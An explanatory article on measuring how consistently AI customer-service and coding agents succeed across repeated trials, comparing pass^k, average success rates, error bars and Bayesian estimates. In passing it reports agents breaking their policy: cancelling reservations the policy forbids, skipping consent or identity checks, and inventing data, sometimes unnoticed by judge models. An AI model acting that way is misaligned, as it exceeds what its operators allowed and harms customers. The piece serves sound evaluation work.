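# Estimating how reliably an AI agent follows policy from a small number of repeated trials

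## How repeated tests of a policy-bound agent work

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions, such as looking up an order, canceling a flight, or issuing a refund. A company that uses an agent to serve customers usually gives it a written policy that sets out what it may do, for whom, and after which checks. A language model's output is partly random, and customers phrase the same request in different ways, so an agent may handle a problem correctly in one conversation and get it wrong in the next. Evaluators therefore run each test case several times and report how often, and how consistently, the agent succeeds.

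Each test case, or task, consists of a user's request, a starting database and a policy that determines the right outcome. A trial (also called a run, rollout, sample or epoch) is one complete attempt by the agent at a task. A test with m tasks and n trials of each produces m × n conversations and, for every task, a count c of the trials that passed.

### One conversation in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of this kind, is a set of customer-service tasks built at the company Sierra. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The shop's database holds 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

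In the first shop task, for example, the agent receives the shop's policy and 15 tools before the conversation starts. Seven of the tools can change the database. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode. The agent must describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it. It must also collect all the items to be exchanged into one list before using the exchange tool, because the tool works only once per order.

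A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer. It is instructed to act as Yusuf Rossi, who wants to swap a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. He will accept a keyboard without a backlight if the shop has no full-size clicky model with coloured lighting, and he wants everything settled in one go. The agent never sees these instructions, and the simulated user sees the agent's messages but not how it uses the database.

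In the trial that Yao and colleagues print, GPT-4o is the agent. Rossi declines to give an email address, so the agent finds his account by name and postcode. It looks up the order and then the keyboards in stock. Rossi settles for the model without a backlight and confirms, and the agent exchanges only the keyboard, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When Rossi then brings up the thermostat, the agent calls the exchange tool again, gets an error, and transfers him to a human agent.

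A conversation normally ends when the simulated user sends a stop signal. A program then compares the database with the one that the annotated correct actions would have produced. For Rossi, the correct action is a single exchange covering both items, but the actual database shows an exchange of only the keyboard, so the trial fails. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain certain facts, such as the two sums of money that another customer asks about. A trial passes only if it meets every condition, with no partial credit. The agent's phrasing and the number of records it consults don't affect the score.

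This scoring depends on the policy allowing only one outcome for each instruction. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until they saw no ambiguity, and ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to find tasks with suspiciously low success rates.

Between two trials of the Rossi task, the instruction, the policy, the tools and the starting database stay the same, and a given tool call always has the same effect on a given database, but the conversation changes. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1 for the simulated user and 0 for the agent, so much of the variation starts with the customer. If Rossi names both items in his opening message, the single exchange is probably easier to get right than if he mentions them in turn. A different model playing the customer would vary the conversation differently.

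### From a count of passes to a probability

A task's success probability, p, is the chance that a given agent passes a new trial of that task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as a fixed but unknown number for each pair of agent and task. On the same task, p changes if the agent or the scoring rule changes.

If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution:

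P(c passes in n trials) = C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c trials out of n. If p = 0.8 and there are four trials, the agent passes all four with probability 0.41, exactly three with probability 0.41, two with probability 0.15, and one or none with probability 0.03. Two evaluators could therefore test the same unchanged agent on the same task, and one could report four passes out of four while the other reports two.

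The natural estimate of p is the pass rate c/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If p = 0.8, the standard error is 0.20 after four trials and 0.04 after a hundred. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. It is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so eighty passes in a hundred trials give an interval from 0.72 to 0.88.

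The method fails at the small counts that agent tests usually produce. Three passes in four give an interval from 0.33 to 1.17, although no probability can exceed 1. Four passes in four give an estimated standard error of zero, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this does not establish that p is exactly 1.

### pass^1, pass@k and pass^k

If an agent passes a given task with probability p, its average success rate, or pass^1, is p averaged over tasks. Two other measures use k independent trials of each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one trial passes, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a single task, averaged over tasks. It suits programming, where automatic checks can pick out an attempt that works. Customer service agents get no second chance, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k trials pass. This is p^k for a single task, again averaged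 over tasks. Plotting pass^k against k gives a reliability curve, which starts at pass^1 and can only stay level or fall.

Since p is unknown, evaluators estimate p^k from c passes in n trials as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only passes. Suppose an agent passes three of four trials and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain only passes, so the estimate is 0.50. Squaring the pass rate instead gives 0.56. Milletarì and Kundu show that squaring overestimates p^2 on average, because it amounts to counting the same trial twice as if it were two separate ones. The estimate of pass@2 is 1, since every pair contains at least one pass. When k equals n, the estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time.

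The order of operations matters. The calculation applies the power to each task separately, then averages the results. Suppose Agent A passes every task with probability 0.8, while Agent B passes the same 80% of the tasks on every trial and always fails the other 20%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| pass^8 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
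| pass@8 | above 0.99 | 0.80 |

Raising the average rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives 0.17, which is right for agent A but far too low for agent B. For k above 1, the average of p^k is always at least as large as the kth power of the average p, and the two are equal only if p is the same on every task. The operator of agent B can also find the kinds of request it fails on and send them to human staff, which wouldn't work for agent A because it could fail on any request.

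Real agents tend to fall between these extremes. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, ran an agent built on GPT 5.4 four times on each of 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Like the two imaginary agents, it had a pass^1 of 0.80. Its pass^4 was 0.60, about halfway between their scores of 0.41 and 0.80.

### Variation within tasks and between tasks

The two agents differ in whether their outcomes vary within tasks or between them. Within-task variance is the variation in outcome between trials of the same task, which equals p(1 − p) for one task. Between-task variance is the variation in p from one task to another. Agent A has an average within-task variance of 0.16 and a between-task variance of zero, while agent B has an average within-task variance of zero and a between-task variance of 0.16. The sum is 0.16 for both because it depends only on the average success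 rate.

A milder version of the contrast appears in real data. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set consists of word problems about small tables, and the other of arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual argument questions, but their success varied more across the table questions.

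Both kinds of variance feed into the uncertainty of the average success rate, but extra trials reduce only one of them. If the tested tasks are random draws from some larger class, the squared standard error is

(between-task variance)/m + (average within-task variance)/(m × n)

With 50 tasks and four trials of each, the standard error is 0.028 for agent A and 0.057 for agent B. More trials of each task would reduce the standard error for agent A but not for agent B, because agent B gets the same result every time it repeats a task. All of agent B's uncertainty comes from which tasks happened to be in the test.

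### Three targets

That last kind of uncertainty matters only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions beyond the tasks tested. A fixed-set claim is about the agent's performance on exactly those tasks, so agent B's average has no error for such a claim. A population claim is about the wider class of tasks from which the tested ones are assumed to be drawn. NIST calls accuracy on the tested tasks benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider class generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

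Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 trials on each of 20 tasks with widely varying success probabilities. The average success rate was 0.48. Its standard error was 0.020 as an estimate for those 20 tasks and 0.073 as an estimate for the wider population of tasks. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct figure for the population.

To support a claim about a population of tasks, the formula also assumes that the tested tasks are independent draws from that population. The tasks in τ-bench are not, because they were written by hand and reworked until each had a single right outcome. Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

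The operator of a deployed agent usually cares about a third target, the stream of real conversations. Milletarì and Kundu show how much the mix of tasks matters with an example in which an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on one kind of task and 0.8 on another. If the harder kind makes up three quarters of the tasks, the average success rate is 0.35. If it makes up one quarter, the average is 0.65. Real customers also send requests that no test writer thought of, and some are vague in the way that τ-bench tried to remove from its tasks. Test statistics cannot measure how real traffic differs from the test, so the operator needs evidence about the traffic itself.

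### Passing a task and following the policy

A trial in τ-bench passes if the database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received the required information. An agent can therefore fail a trial without violating policy, or pass despite a violation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of an agent that processes a correct return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

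Many failures involve no broken rule. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed shop trials by GPT-4o, 55% resulted from a wrong detail or wrong information, such as picking the wrong lamp from the stock list, and 25% from a wrong decision under the shop's rules, as in the Rossi trial. Sometimes an error in the answer key causes the failure. The cleaned version of the airline tasks, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of the original 50. The answer keys for some of the discarded tasks included flight cancellations that the policy forbids, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed those tasks.

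Hidden violations are also common, though the figures depend on what counts as a violation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a language model to check the transcripts of successful τ-bench trials by three agents, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the trials. Their definition is broad and includes misstating the policy, inventing data and leaving a customer's question unanswered. Still, when they read all 131 flagged airline cases, they confirmed about 94% of them. Scores based on the final database are especially likely to miss procedural violations, because the database doesn't record the order of steps. In the telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench, Kang and colleagues found that only 35.4% of the GPT 5.4 agent's passing trials met every check, such as those for identification, consent and diagnosis before repair.

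Replacing the database comparison with a model that reads the transcript can let policy violations pass. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation against the policy. The database comparison fails the trial, but the judging model reads a polite, smooth conversation and passes it. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes, and the standard judge passed at least 10 of them.

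Measuring compliance therefore requires a separate pass/fail mark for every trial, whether or not the task succeeded. The violation rate, the share of conversations in which the agent breaks its policy, is calculated from that mark alone. It doesn't measure usefulness, since an agent that refuses every request may break no rule, so some tests combine compliance with task success. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each of 47 simulated cases of helping patients obtain care, with software that checked permission and evidence at every action. In 254 of the 921 trials that reached all the required outcomes, the agent broke at least one procedural rule.

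The definitions of pass^1 and pass^k stay the same, with c as the number of trials that earn the chosen mark. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both reached the outcomes without breaking a rule in 52.5% of their trials. Claude Opus 5 did so in all three trials for 27.7% of the 47 cases and Grok 4.6 for 38.3%, a difference of five cases.

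## The case for counting only tasks passed every time

In BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 tied on average but differed in how many cases they passed every time. For customer-service agents, many evaluators think the number of cases passed every time is what matters. They give no credit for a task the agent passes only sometimes, and report pass^k, often with k equal to the number of trials.

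### From pass@k to pass^k

Pass^k began as a reversal of pass@k, a measure that Yao and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on language models trained to write code. Pass@k suits work that automatic tests can check, and it can also guide training. A large gap between pass^1 and pass@k means that a model can already produce solutions, but not consistently, and further training might make them more frequent. Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what such training achieves.

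Customer service has no equivalent of a programmer's automatic tests. Yao and colleagues left out designs in which the agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts over, because real agents "only have one chance to serve the user". Even if the agent could try again, an operator often couldn't tell that it needed to. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on business tasks at Microsoft and found that many failed trials ended cleanly after valid changes to the database. The mistakes showed up only when the results were compared with an answer key, which operators don't have for live conversations.

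Some actions also can't be retried. The Rossi trial failed because an order can be exchanged only once, and similar limits apply to returns, cancellations and changes to pending orders. Test software restores the database before every trial, so one trial's mistakes don't carry over to the next. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the usual formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Pass^k therefore describes k customers who each make the same request for the first time, rather than one customer who tries k times.

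The last part of the argument is that requests recur. Yao and colleagues had in mind systems that handle millions of conversations and should treat different people with the same request alike. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes eight of ten trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. (An agent with a true success probability of 0.8 would manage this 17% of the time, so ten trials give only a rough estimate.)

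That interpretation is correct only if all eight users want the same thing. If each user's request is drawn at random from the tested tasks, the chance that the agent serves all eight is its average success rate to the eighth power. Agent B always fails the same fifth of its tasks, so it would serve all eight users only 17% of the time, the same as agent A, even though B's pass^8 is far higher. Pass^k measures how dependably an agent handles a particular kind of request, not its chance of getting through a day without complaints, so it helps an operator decide which kinds of request to hand over.

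Repeated trials can also reveal a worse failure than a single trial shows. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared three ways of answering questions from company data, asking each of 20 questions three times. It credited a question only if all three attempts passed, because an answer that is right once in three is "not a capability a practitioner can deploy". One system, which turns questions into database queries, was inconsistent on four of the five questions that needed several linked lookups. On such questions, it could decline to answer in one attempt and give a false answer in another. A single attempt might have shown only the harmless failure.

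### Results from τ-bench and its successors

GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024. Its average success rate was 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, its pass^8 was just under 25%. If it had had the same 61.2% chance on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have handled some tasks far more reliably than others.

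Even passing these shop tasks consistently was weak evidence that the agent was following the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its average score fell by only 4.4 percentage points on the shop tasks, where the rules are close to common sense. It fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary.

Later agents do better on shop tasks (the GPT 5.4 agent's pass^4 on τ²-bench is 0.60), but harder tasks bring the scores down again. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench with 97 banking tasks in which the agent must find the rules, and even some of its tools, in a collection of 698 documents. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best average, 25.5%, and no combination of model and search method exceeded 13.4% on pass^4. The best average rose to just 39.7% when the agents received the necessary documents directly,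 so search was only part of the difficulty.

### Twenty trials of 507 business tasks

Li and colleagues ran many more trials, on newer models. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks, divided almost evenly among an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The simulated user often opens with an incomplete request and gives more facts only when the agent asks. A program compares the final database with the single correct result, and 30 of the tasks also have a requirement for the agent's final message. Eighteen models attempted every task 20 times. The table shows five of these models.

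| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed 20 times in 20 | Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

The average success rates of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to tell apart, given their margins of error, but Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5% of the tasks every time and GPT-5.4 only 25.2%. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth of the 18 on average success and second on tasks passed every time. It resembles agent B, since it passed every trial or failed every trial on most tasks. Kimi-K3 is closer to agent A, with mixed results on four tasks in five.

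GPT-5.4 has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but an operator who wanted to automate whole kinds of request and send the rest to staff would have good reason to choose GPT-6 Astra, which passed 103 more tasks in all 20 trials. This difference in ranking is the best evidence for pass^k in current data, because even a perfectly precise average would not reveal it. The result applies only to these tasks. Li and colleagues don't present them as a representative sample of office work, and their simulated user is always cooperative.

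### Inconsistency without a simulated customer

In all these tests the simulated user's wording changes from trial to trial, which might cause some of the inconsistency. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, removed this variation by putting 739 fixed questions to a deployed Adobe system that searches product documentation and writes an answer. They asked each question ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings.

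The system found the right page in 61.5% of the runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and all ten times for 50.9%. If every question had the same 61.5% chance of success, fewer than 1% would have succeeded all ten times. So the system was dependable on about half the questions, failed every time on almost a third, and was inconsistent on the remaining 18.5%.

Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of runs whose answers differed in substance and looked for the first step where the runs diverged. In a fifth of these pairs, the runs first differed in how many searches the system launched at the start. In 185 pairs, the answers contradicted each other on a fact even though the search steps matched. The percentages themselves measure search rather than answers, since an answer can be right because of another page, or wrong despite the right one.

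*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies the same standard to single questions that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families of four close variants of one simple problem, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed consistently across both the variants and repeated runs. The top five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and 100% on family pass@4, the lenient counterpart. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

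Using variants makes the test more like real use, since two customers with the same problem rarely phrase it identically. But the exam has no tools, policy or conversation, so we can infer little from it about how an agent would perform. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs, so the gap would probably be smaller for easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent that handles refunds by text seldom needs it.

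### The choice of k

The argument for pass^k doesn't determine what k should be. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a general test of agents, uses three trials, as do *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage data analysis, and CAR-bench, which held a competition in 2026. Others use four, eight, ten or 20. These numbers probably reflect testing budgets more than estimates of how often a request recurs. The choice of k can change which agent scores higher. On Thinkingbox-Bench, GPT-5.4 leads GPT-6 Astra by seven percentage points when k is 1 and trails it by 20 points when k is 20.

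Supporters can answer by publishing the whole reliability curve, which shows where the ranking of two agents reverses. An operator can then choose a k that suits the business, such as the number of times a given request arrives in a week. This is a good answer, though it gives up the appeal of a single score.

When trials receive a graded score, evaluators must also choose a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* counts a trial as passed at 0.75 or above, and also reports how the pass^3 ranking of models changes with other marks. Between 0.70 and 0.80 the order changed little, with a Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means the same order) of at least 0.89. At 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74.

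A related complaint is that pass^k falls as k grows, so scores with different k are not comparable. GPT-4o's pass^8 in 2024 was about 25%, and GPT-5.4 passed about 25% of Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 trials. If all tasks were equally hard, a score of 25% would require a success probability per trial of 0.84 with k = 8 and 0.93 with k = 20. The two sets of tasks also differ, so the matching scores are a coincidence.

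The remedy is to compare agents only on the same tasks and at the same k, which is easy if evaluators publish the number of passes for each task. With 20 trials per task, anyone can calculate pass^4 or pass^8 from those counts. Estimating pass^20 from four trials, however, requires assumptions about how the agent would perform in more trials.

### One failure or twenty

When k equals the number of trials, a task with 19 passes in 20 scores zero, the same as a task with none. This can hide differences that a company would quickly notice if it switched models. Kimi-K3 passed every trial on 68 Thinkingbox tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 70, but Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57% of its trials overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 32%.

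The defence of pass^k is that it identifies requests an agent can handle unsupervised. If an agent succeeds on a request with probability 0.95, it will fail about 50 of every thousand customers who make that request, which may be too many when each failure is a wrong refund. But an agent that never succeeds would fail all of them, and an operator with staff to correct mistakes needs to know which of the two agents it has. The objection therefore holds when pass^k is the only figure in a report, but is much weaker when the report also gives the average.

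The problem is worst on hard tasks, where a strict count may give every agent a score of zero. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the standard estimate gives zero for any task with fewer than k passes and so separates models poorly on difficult tasks. They instead used a shortcut, raising each task's pass rate to the power k, which overestimates pass^k on average. With this shortcut, GPT-5.4's pass^20 is 30.6%, although it passed only 25.2% of tasks every time.

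*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability by whether an agent succeeds at a task in every run. When it compares two versions of an agent, it also compares the number of passes on each task. This shows an improvement from two passes in five runs to four, which the strict count would miss because neither version passes every time.

Running more trials than k softens the cliff without changing the measure. With 19 passes in 20 trials, the standard estimate of pass^k is 1 − k/20, which is 0.80 for k = 4 and 0.60 for k = 8. A variant called G-Pass@k goes further and requires only a set share of the k trials to pass. For a task with c passes in n trials, the estimate is the proportion of all possible groups of k trials that contain at least that share of passes:

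G-Pass@k = sum of C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), for j from the required number of passes up to k

The score is called pass^k when all k trials must pass, and pass@k when one pass is enough. The table compares the scores for one task after 20 trials. In the last column, at least six of eight trials must pass.

| Passes in 20 trials | pass^20 | Shortcut, (c/20)^20 | pass^8 | G-Pass@8, share of 75% |
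|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G-Pass@k separates the middling tasks much better, but it also gives full marks to a task that the agent failed once. It therefore lacks the requirement that made pass^k attractive, which is that the agent pass every trial. Whether that matters depends on the failure. An operator may accept sending one customer in 20 to a human agent unnecessarily, but it is hard to justify accepting one forbidden refund in 20 when the policy allows none. The evaluator also has to choose and defend the share of trials that the agent must pass.

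### Failures that are not the agent's

A strict count is also sensitive to faults in the test. Li and colleagues count server errors and other technical breakdowns as failed trials. Of 9,157 conversations they examined for another purpose, 63 (0.7%) had ended in a technical error. If such errors occurred at random in 0.7% of trials, an agent that never made a mistake would pass 99.3% of trials on average, but it would pass only 87% of tasks in all 20 trials. A simulated user that occasionally gives the agent false information would have a similar effect.

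Evaluators can reduce this problem by rerunning trials that break down for technical reasons and by reading the transcripts of tasks with only one or two failures. An error in the answer key, like those Princeton found among τ-bench's airline tasks, instead makes a correct agent fail every trial, so it lowers the average score at least as much as it lowers pass^k.

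## The case for one well-measured average success rate

A strict count treats 19 passes in 20 the same as zero, so it discards much of the information in repeated trials. Some evaluators think trials should be repeated mainly to measure the average success rate precisely, and that a report should give that average with a margin of error.

### An average with an error attached

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard version of this proposal. Miller complains that developers print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be chance, and recommends treating a test as an experiment. The tasks count as a random sample from a larger, unseen class, so the result is a population claim. The evaluator first averages the trials of each task, then calculates the standard error from the spread of those task averages:

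standard error = √( sum of (task average − overall average)² / (m × (m − 1)) )

The standard error captures variation both within and between tasks, with no need to separate them. Miller suggests printing it in parentheses beneath the score, next to the number of tasks.

The formula assumes independent tasks, but tests often contain groups of related ones, such as several questions about the same passage. For these, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between scores in the same group. On one reading test, it was three times the ordinary standard error. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the effect of ignoring this grouping. Across repeated draws of 100 mathematics problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates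 supplied ten problems each. With the ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method similar to Miller's correction, raised this to 85%. A customer-service test with ten variants of each of ten requests could have the same problem.

To compare two agents on the same tasks, Miller subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error of the differences. Tasks that are hard for both agents then add little noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much this helps across many pairs of models. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points before a simple comparison of single trials is statistically significant. Pairing the tasks and averaging many trials reduces the required gap to between two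 and four points. Wang found that within-task noise, which repetition can remove, is usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons.

Miller's 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, also needs a fairly large number of tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that such intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. They advise against using the method with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and both halves of τ-bench are smaller than that.

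### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 coding tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much a single trial of each task can mislead. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automatic tests check the result. It combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 trials. The tasks have no simulated user or service policy, so all the variation comes from the agent and its computing environment.

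The table gives the average success rate for each combination, with the standard deviation of the ten single-run scores in parentheses.

| Model and scaffold | Developer's suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
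| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its suggested temperature. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least two points about a third of the time, and developers often announce improvements of that size.

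The average success rate is noisier on smaller tests. If the average within-task variance stayed the same, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would rise to 4.7 points on 50 tasks, the number in the original τ-bench airline set.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs two runs to detect a five-point improvement, nine for two points and 36 for one point. These run counts are valid only for claims about the 500 tasks tested, because every run uses the same tasks. Wang criticises this practice in other work because the spread between runs doesn't reflect which tasks happened to be in the test. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, ten runs give a standard error of about 0.5 points for the 500 tasks, but about 1.6 points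 for a wider population if the tasks are treated as a random sample of it.

The study also shows that an average success rate doesn't measure how consistent an agent is across repeated trials. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had an average of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The first agent's chance of solving a task five times in a row was therefore less than half its average, while the second agent's was more than three quarters of its average.

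### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation never fell at temperature 0, and it rose in four of the six pairings. This happened even though a model at temperature 0 always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so one run should in theory be enough.

This inconsistency comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and with the number of requests a server processes together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports temperature-0 tests under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, in which rounding errors sometimes reversed the order of the two most probable tokens. More precise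 arithmetic reduced the inconsistency considerably, but an evaluator who rents a model over the internet usually can't choose it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the same inconsistency in rented models.

A single different token can change the rest of an agent's attempt. With nano-agent, the median pair of DeepSWE-preview runs first differed at token 5 at the suggested temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, which is still very early in the attempt. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how a web framework divides lists into pages. Two temperature-0 runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked only in the file it expected to need, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

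Miller's separate reason for leaving the temperature alone is that changing it changes the agent under test. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other when the temperature changed. Even if the average stays the same, a lower temperature may only move variation from within tasks to between them. In Miller's example, a model's success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1, which removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance, which more trials cannot reduce.

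### A Bayesian estimate of p

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, keep the average as the main score but calculate its uncertainty by a Bayesian method. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p seem plausible before any trials. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c passes in n trials, the evaluator multiplies the prior by the probability of that result at each value of p, then rescales so that the total is 1. The outcome is the posterior, which describes what is plausible after the trials. With a uniform prior it is

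posterior density ∝ p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

This is a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1, and its mean is (c + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose an agent passes seven of eight trials. The posterior mean is 8/10, or 0.80, a little below the pass rate of 0.875. The middle 95% of the posterior, called a 95% credible interval, runs from 0.52 to 0.97. Given the prior, p has a 95% chance of lying in that range, a 23% chance of exceeding 0.9 and a 2% chance of being below 0.5. Unlike the usual formula, this method never gives an interval that extends above 1, and it works for a perfect record, giving an interval from 0.66 to just under 1 for eight passes in eight trials. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals of this kind had close to the right coverage even in very small simulated tests.

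The prior can include earlier results, such as trials of the agent's previous version. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, a few old trials per question improved the ranking of updated models when new trials were scarce. With 16 old trials per question, the old data helped at first but hurt the ranking as new results came in, because it outweighed them.

A uniform prior can also distort the average over a whole test. Suppose agent B, which always passes or always fails a given task, takes four trials of each of 50 tasks and passes 40 of the tasks every time. The method estimates p as 5/6 on those 40 tasks and 1/6 on the other ten. The average is 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.74, although the agent's true average is 0.80. The uniform prior on each task assumes that middling probabilities are common, and four trials are too few to correct it. Hariri and colleagues also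 show how to convert the uncertainty back to the scale of the plain average, which gives 0.80 with an interval of about 0.74 to 0.86. That figure is better to publish after a handful of trials, but it still supports only a fixed-set claim, since their calculation takes the tasks as given.

### Which rankings settle first

The distortion doesn't affect rankings if every agent attempts the same tasks n times each. The Bayesian estimate is then (n × average + 1)/(n + 2), which puts the agents in the same order as the plain average. The ranking experiments by Hariri and colleagues therefore compare the plain average with pass@k and related metrics.

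One study tested 20 language models on the problems from four mathematics competitions, 80 times each, and used the ranking by average success rate after all 80 trials as the reference. Ten trials were enough for the ranking by average to reach a Kendall correlation above 0.90 with that reference. Rankings by pass@k, pass^k and G-Pass@k agreed with it less closely at the same number of trials. In a comparison of 11 of the models on one competition, the ranking by average took a mean of 27 trials to settle permanently into the reference order, compared with 49 for the best version of pass@k. On another competition the figures were 44 and 70, and on a third the ranking by average often failed to settle within 80 trials.

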